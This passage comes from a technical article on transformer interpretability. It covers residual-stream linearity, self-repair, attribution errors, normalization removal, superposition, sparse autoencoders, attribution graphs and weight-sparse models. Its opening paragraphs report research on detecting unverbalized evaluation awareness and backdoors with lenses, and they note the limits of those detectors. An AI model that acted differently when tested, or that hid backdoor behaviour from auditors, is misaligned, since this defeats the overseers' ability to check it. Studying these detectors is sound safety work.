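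It is also unclear how well the lens would detect such suspicions without a researcher reading the words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict whether a model prepared for such tests would produce a marker. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With Anthropic's word list, the median over four benchmarks was 0.531. A longer list, paired with a list of contrasting words, raised the median to 0.717. Scores ranged from 0.821 on ordinary chat requests to 0.516, no better than chance, on a set called Triggers.

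An auditor looking for hidden behaviour also has to choose the right prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to detect backdoors, notes that earlier analyses read the model's states on prompts that elicit the behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and the auditor usually doesn't know the trigger. On prompts without it, the concept may never enter the residual stream, in which case no lens can show it.

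## Does adding to the stream make the network linear?

The logit lens leaves out the later layers, and the J-lens replaces them with an averaged linear approximation. Direct logit attribution and virtual weights similarly ignore how the layers in between respond to a vector as it passes through the stream. Researchers often defend these simplifications by pointing to the architecture. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", because every layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix and ends by adding the result of another matrix multiplication.

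A linear function satisfies $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, so adding $y$ to the input has the same effect whatever $x$ is. If the rest of a transformer were linear in this sense, knowing what a head added to the stream would be enough to predict the effect of removing that head.

### Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asks in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* what exactly the stream is linear in. He places the outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ of all earlier attention and MLP layers side by side in a matrix $H$. Leaving out the embedding, a late state is this matrix multiplied by a list of ones:

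$$h_\ell = o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n = H\mathbf{1}$$

The state is therefore linear in the outputs. Now suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$. The outputs up to layer $q$ stay the same, but every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output. The new state is

$$h'_\ell = H'\mathbf{1} + v$$

and in general $H'$ differs from $H$. The difference depends on the activation functions in the MLP layers, on normalization and on attention, which may now bring in different information from other positions. No simple rule gives the new outputs from the old ones and $v$.

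Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, because its current state is also a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with a weight of 1 for the most recent layer and 0 for the others. He also thinks it matters little that each layer starts with a matrix multiplication, because the whole function can still be highly non-linear.

Hewitt concludes that the architecture alone doesn't justify the logit lens or steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Both methods may still work. Residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions in which added vectors carry through to the output, but only experiments can show how well they carry through. Hewitt accepts only the last step, from the final state to the logits, as linear.

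Elhage and colleagues would agree with most of the mathematics, since they treated a model as linear only if it had no MLP layers and its attention weights were held fixed. The disagreement is about how useful the sum is. Hewitt's comparison with other networks is formally correct, but in a network without residual connections only one term is non-zero, so the sum doesn't divide the result among the layers. In GPT-2 small the sum has 157 terms, which a researcher can compare.

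### Describing a run and predicting a change

The sum describes a finished run exactly if the normalization scale is fixed at its value from that run. Predicting the effect of changing a component also requires knowing how the later layers' outputs would change.

As a made-up example, let the stream be a single number that equals the logit difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo". The embedding adds 1 and a head adds 3. An MLP layer then reads the stream $x$ and adds $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$. In the normal run, $x$ is 4, the MLP layer adds −2, and the logit difference is

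$$1 + 3 - 2 = 2$$

Direct logit attribution correctly gives the head a contribution of 3. The table compares two predictions based on this sum with what the model would do.

| Head's output | Logit difference predicted from the sum | MLP layer's actual output | Actual logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 0 (removed) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 (doubled) | 5 | −5 | 2 |

Removing the head reduces the model's preference for "Paris" by 1 rather than 3, and doubling the head's output doesn't increase it. The model still prefers "Paris" without the head, although subtracting the head's contribution from the sum would put "Tokyo" ahead. Similarly, experiments on language models have found that some components matter less than their contributions suggest, and that some later components matter only when something else is missing.

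### Self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early example of self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputed the outputs of the later layers.

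McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. If later layers only built on earlier ones, the drop should have been at least as large as that effect. In some examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they removed attention layer 18. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the removal. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

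*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout caused GPT-2's backup heads. But McGrath and colleagues' model shows the same behaviour and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

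$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta d$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on a million tokens, as did heads in other model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. This means a rule such as "the model restores 70%" doesn't work for individual heads.

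Part of the repair requires no response from any other head or neuron. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, because components that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal, and nothing else changes, the logit changes by

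$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The same change of scale would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3, so this form of repair matters more for single logits than for differences between them.

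Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization alone replaced around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. They also found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP layer. These neurons normally pushed the output in the opposite direction from the head, and pushed less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of them restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

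Gong, Lu and colleagues found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that, in GPT-2 small's circuit for names, removing the name movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To find such backups, they measured each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking separated the known backup heads from the others with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. However, their method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

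### A response that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many "repair" components follow the same rule before and after another component is removed, although the word suggests that they switch on when the other fails. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed, leaving no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (the signal from the opposite statement).

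They then measured how much each of 81 later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the correct answer. For most of them, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

In a made-up example with $E_0 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.8$, the unit contributes −0.3 in the normal run and 0.5 after the removal. The unit was already offsetting part of the signal before the removal, but someone who compared only these two runs might think that the removal had activated a backup.

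The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, outside the normal range, the responses levelled off. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for names also followed a line.

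These results make Hewitt's objection less severe in practice, since a network can respond almost linearly to moderate changes even without a guarantee of linearity. They don't make predictions from direct logit attribution reliable, though, because those predictions treat the slope of every later component as zero, and real components often have nonzero slopes. The sample also favours clear cases, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth.

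*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Removing these retrieval heads completely made selected backup heads contribute more, but removing only what they passed directly to the backup heads did not. The backup heads must therefore also respond to changes that reach them through other components.

### When later heads erase an earlier one

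Direct logit attribution can also give credit to a component whose output hardly survives. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components clear the stream for later use, and Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers. They followed the output $b$ of one head in the first layer and measured how much of it remained in the stream $a$:

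$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the whole vector is present, and 0 means that the stream contains nothing in its direction. The value was about 1 after the head wrote to the stream and stayed near 1 through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after attention in the third layer. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically cancelled 91% of the first head's output.

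To test whether these heads were responding to the first head, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the information that the six heads copied. The value then stayed at 0.91, so the first head's output had evidently caused the six heads to remove it.

This makes direct logit attribution misleading for individual components, though the total is still correct, because the original vector and the vectors that cancel it are separate terms in the sum. Across 30 texts, the six heads removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions.

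Janiak and colleagues also constructed prompts on which the head looked important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers gave the head input from 300 unrelated texts, it received about the same credit, so it can't have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The same test greatly changed the credit given to other high-scoring heads, as it should if they were using the prompt. The study examined one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to produce the error, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

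Later evidence suggests that partial erasure is widespread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two vectors often pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern did not appear between layers further apart, nor in Microsoft's Phi models or GPT-2, the model used in much of the research on components.

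When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output, the next layer's opposition to it changed almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead of the opposite one, much as in self-repair. They also used derivatives to find which parts of a layer's output the next layer opposes. In some directions the derivative was about −1, so if a small vector $\Delta$ was added, the next layer added about $-\Delta$ and cancelled it. In others the derivative was about 0.5, so the next layer added about $0.5\Delta$ and strengthened it.

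The researchers suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. Whatever the reason, anyone who reads the stream after a single layer may see content that the next layer will delete.

### Language models without normalization

Normalization affects the input of every attention and MLP layer as well as the final step to the logits. Elhage and colleagues treated its scale as a factor that changes the weight of every path through it. This works for one run, but it makes paths through different layers hard to compare, because each layer has its own scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the problem from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the varying scale with a constant:

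$$\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma(h)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{h - \mu}{\bar\sigma}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is an average over many tokens. Replacing every scale at once ruined the models, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement. They also added a penalty that kept the scale similar across token positions. The process took 300 to 800 training steps.

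The table below gives the average loss in nats on two collections of text. The columns with normalization show the better result from either the original model or a copy that received the same amount of extra training.

| Model | Web text, with | Web text, without | Filtered Pile, with | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
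| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

For GPT-2 small on web text, the difference of 0.067 means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Longer training didn't close the gap. The filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, leaves out texts with tokens that never occurred in the additional training data. On the unfiltered version, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 while its median loss barely changed, because the model was extremely confident and wrong on a tiny share of the texts.

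The models without normalization were generally too confident. Some neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium normally regulate confidence by changing the normalization scale, and they had no effect once normalization was removed. Normalization is therefore somewhat useful, even though the models predict most text nearly as well without it.

Baroni and colleagues then tested direct logit attribution on 1,000 texts. They compared each head's score with how much the correct token's logit changed when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recalculated the normalization. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. Without normalization, the error was exactly zero, as it must be when the remaining step is linear. The 49% figure is for single logits and may differ for the logit differences that most circuit studies use.

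The test held every other component fixed, so it left out self-repair by heads and MLP layers. The scores therefore may not predict the effect of ablation, despite the zero error here. Removing normalization did not improve the gradient estimates of attribution patching, which differed from exact patching about as much as before on 480 sentences about names like John and Mary. The main source of error must lie in attention and the MLP layers.

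### Checking each approximation

Steering gives a direct test of how well an added vector carries through. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how closely 24 families of concepts lined up with the output vocabulary at each layer. If $C$ is the final normalization and unembedding, steering with a vector $d$ should work where

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

The score predicted the success of steering with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Some concepts were present in the stream but not lined up with the output, and steering them had no effect until late layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that results also vary between behaviours, and that a vector taken from one layer often works poorly in a distant one. It treats such failures as signs of where a linear description of the model stops being accurate.

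The other methods depend on different approximations, and a researcher can test each one by changing the model and recomputing the outputs of the later layers.

| Method | Approximation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Later components and the final scale do not respond | Patch the component and measure the logit difference; give it unrelated input and see whether its credit changes |
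| Virtual weights and path expansion | Attention weights and scales stay fixed, and layers in between do not interfere | Patch the single connection, then recompute attention and normalization |
| Attribution patching | The gradient stays the same throughout the change | Patch the highest-ranked components exactly, along with a random sample of the others |
| Logit lens | Later layers do not change the meaning of a direction | Replace the displayed concept and see whether the answer changes as expected |
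| Jacobian lens | The average response suits the text at hand | Compare the average with the derivative for that text, and make swaps at several strengths |
| Steering | The effect grows with the vector's strength and carries over to new prompts | Vary the strength, use new prompts and compare with random vectors of the same length |

A value inserted by patching may create a combination that never occurs in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda recommend against using zeros as replacement values, because they change the length of the stream most, and recommend holding the normalization scale fixed during an ablation. Repeating the test with the scale free to change then shows how much of the effect comes from normalization.

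## Are attention heads and neurons the right parts to study?

A researcher can isolate a neuron, measure exactly what it adds to a logit, confirm the result by patching, and still not know what the neuron is for. The architecture defines the boundaries between components, but training doesn't require each component to do a single job.

Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, which researchers call polysemanticity. If a neuron were active on both recipes and legal citations, researchers who tested it only on recipes would call it a cooking neuron, and further tests on recipes would seem to confirm this. Attention heads have the same problem. GPT-2 small's induction heads do one job on repeated text and another in the circuit for names. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue that whole heads and layers play many unrelated roles across different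 texts, so they look for smaller units.

### More features than dimensions

The residual stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1 (25 × 4). About as many neurons in later layers take their input from the same dimensions.

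A model could cope with this through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. For example, two dimensions have room for three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\right)$$

If only A is present, the state is (1, 0), and its dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so a later layer detects only A. If A and B are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

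Each coordinate responds to more than one feature. The first, for example, is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If the coordinates were neurons, each would have several meanings.

Overlapping features interfere less in a larger space. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value. If ten other features of strength 1 are active, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about $\sqrt{10/768} \approx 0.11$. With a hundred, it is about 0.36. The stream could therefore have directions for thousands of features, as long as only a few are active at a time.

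Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Finding neurons with several meanings doesn't prove it, because Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that such neurons can also form in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### Do single coordinates of the stream mean anything?

In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream have no individual meaning. Suppose we rotate every vector in the stream with a matrix $R$ and adjust the weights to match. A layer that used to read the stream $x$ with the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ now reads the rotated stream $Rx$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$:

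$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}\,x$$

If we rotate everything that the layers write to the residual stream, and adjust the weights that read from it to undo the rotation, each layer receives the same numbers as before. The model's outputs stay the same, apart from small effects of normalization, although every coordinate of the residual stream has changed. Direct logit attribution and virtual weights also stay the same, since they consist of dot products, which a rotation doesn't change.

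The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because the activation function processes each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. When the architecture singles out certain axes in this way, researchers say the space has a privileged basis.

Trained models don't quite fit the theory. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. If features pointed in random directions, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute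 value at least once in a test set of about 131,000 tokens.

They also measured kurtosis, which needs no such threshold. It is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are extreme. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The trained model's stream had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3, as the theory predicts.

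The researchers then tested possible causes:

- **Normalization.** Standard normalization treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Training a model with a version that doesn't made the extreme values, if anything, more pronounced.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the weights of the trained model changed its loss by only tiny amounts.
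- **Shared coordinates during training.** The researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the normal model, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations, but they almost vanished when the rotations differed. The layers evidently create the extreme values together, by working in the same coordinates. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights during training. It scales the update of each stored weight separately, so it treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. The researchers attribute the extreme values to Adam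 only provisionally, because they identified it by ruling out other causes. Whether or not Adam is the cause, the extreme values look like a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

### Learning a new set of parts

If neither coordinates nor neurons match the features, researchers can try to learn the features' directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $h$ from the model, describes it with a few active features, and reconstructs it:

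$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its direction. There are usually several times as many features as dimensions. The second term penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate, without switching any feature off.

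A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which the feature is most active. J-lens vectors are another set of directions, but each corresponds to a token, whereas an autoencoder can also learn features that don't correspond to any token.

Autoencoder features don't show how an MLP layer turns one feature into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note that a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so a circuit traced through them becomes too large to read or mixes general rules with details of one input. They instead use a transcoder, a wider MLP layer that learns to produce the original layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its neurons active at a time. Those neurons are the features, and a researcher can calculate virtual weights between them.

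Ameisen and colleagues went further with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to the output of their own MLP layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the activities of the features in layer $k$, the reconstructed output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. However, if the original model does strengthen "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter explanation hides this. Training also takes a lot of computation. According to Barez and colleagues, training the features for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-center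 chip.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the active features on one prompt lead to a particular output token. Its edges are numbers. If the source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and the total weight of the direct paths from $s$ to a later feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

For example, an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give an edge of 0.6. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. This works because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalization scales. Error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

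The features are new, but the rest of the graph depends on the same properties of transformers as the earlier methods.

| Part of the graph | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| Starting points: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens | A finite vocabulary |
| End points: the logits of likely next tokens | A finite vocabulary and the unembedding |
| Edges between features at the same position | Additive outputs in the residual stream |
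| Edges between features at different positions | OV circuits, with attention weights held fixed |

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some features compute the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed.

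A companion paper applied the method to nine behaviours of Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended this work.

The features only partly reproduce the models. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with the output of their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model, with an average of 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million features and an average of 235 active.

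For a single prompt, adding the missing errors back makes the output of the feature-based replacement model match the original's exactly, but this doesn't prove that the two work the same way. To test this, the researchers made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Still, the graphs predicted which features would respond most when another feature was removed, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

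Freezing the attention weights leaves out an important part of some explanations. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows that it does so because "Sally" appeared earlier. The graph doesn't show that an induction head found the name by matching "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues' analysis of the QK circuit explained this step, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the loss of that explanation as a kind of regression. The graph of a multiple-choice question shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option.

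The graphs also omit features that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared prompts about "Michael Jordan" with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", much as earlier studies used minimal pairs.

### Doubts about learned features

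Learned features depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Combining several runs makes the results more reliable but takes more computing power.

Even if an autoencoder reconstructs the state perfectly, its features may not be the ones the model uses. In the two-dimensional example, A and B together give the state (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can describe this state as A plus B, with a total activity of 2. It can also learn a fourth direction, D = (0.5, 0.87), and describe the state as D alone, with an activity of 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is lower for D. If A and B often occur together, training may produce a combined feature even though the model stores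 two separate ones.

Something similar happens when one concept includes another. A feature for words that start with "s" may stay inactive on "short" because the feature for that word already includes part of its direction. Researchers call this absorption, and it makes the general feature an unreliable detector. Large sets of features also tend to split a concept into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand, which is laborious and may lose information.

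For these reasons, Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one approximate description among several, and testing each important feature by intervention. If researchers know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples, they can often detect it better with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

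*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions whether compact circuits require learned features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which is a vector in the residual stream and has no privileged basis. The paper instead used the neurons' activations, before the layer turns them into that vector. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller on a task in which Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "like" rather than "likes" after "The athlete that the managers".

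With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. A different attribution rule closed the remaining gap. It freezes attention weights, normalization scales and part of the activation function, and needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated nearly all of that preference. Using neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, because they are part of the original model.

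A small circuit can still be hard to describe if its parts also respond to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with the model's neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found the features much easier to interpret by two automated measures. Neurons may still be good enough for finding out which parts matter, at least on tasks like verb agreement.

### Training models with fewer connections

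Another approach is to train models whose own parts are easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt, the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. If $u$ is the list of their inputs, the outputs are

$$u \odot \mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

A neuron with a large input suppresses the others, so more neurons specialise in one concept. But the suppressed neurons keep small activations that mix many features, and the next normalization step can enlarge these again.

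In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero, so this restriction gives the coordinates a special role that they lack in a normal transformer.

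Gao and colleagues compared models on 20 tasks they wrote, each with two possible next tokens, by removing as many parts as they could while keeping the loss on each task low. The circuits that remained in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a normal model with the same loss on general code.

One circuit determines whether the model closes a piece of text in the code with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, where each node is a neuron or a single channel of the residual stream or an attention head. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

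Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. This should fail on long lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. For example, two opening brackets would give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40 tokens, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Normal models of similar ability made the same mistake.

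These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as normal models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. In the more complex circuits, some parts still have several meanings. As a possible way to avoid the extra computation, the researchers trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from an existing normal model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the normal model, the normal model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This test is preliminary and covered only simple tasks.

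A small circuit for one task doesn't show what its parts do elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single MLP weights on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't.

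Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring the weight only at positions where the rule applies reduces that increase to 2 units, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it only at the other positions reduces the increase to 9 units, a recovery of 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of non-zero weights whose rule passed.

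| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (children's stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Normal model (same stories and architecture) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a normal model (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two story models, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable short rule about sixfold. But even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no such rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, so someone still has to work out what the weight does in those cases.

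### Splitting the residual stream

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, changed the stream itself. Their model keeps two vectors at each position and adds them together when a layer needs both:

$$x = x_t + x_e$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the MLP layers add to it. Attention computes its weights from both streams but copies information only from the token stream.

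Kerce and Fox also limited how heads share information. In a normal transformer, the matrices that produce values and outputs can mix all the dimensions. They gave each head its own channel and tested versions that allow different amounts of exchange between channels. With one adjustable number for each pair of heads, a six-head model has a table of 36 numbers, which is small enough to read directly.

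In models with up to 29 million parameters, trained on school materials, this exchange between heads raised the loss by 2.5% compared with unrestricted mixing. Keeping the channels completely separate, including in the MLP layers, raised it by 7.9%, from 2.42 to 2.62 nats, so the models gave the correct token about 18% less probability on average. These comparisons used models that already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss by about another 3%.

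In one version, attention doesn't update the token stream, and everything the model computes goes into the context stream. This hardly affected the loss (2.66, compared with 2.67 when attention updated the token stream). Each head then copies only from the original embeddings, so a large attention weight on a word refers to that word alone. But the context stream still influences which words each head attends to, and a head with its own channel may still perform several unrelated functions.

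## What happens in networks that lack one of these properties?

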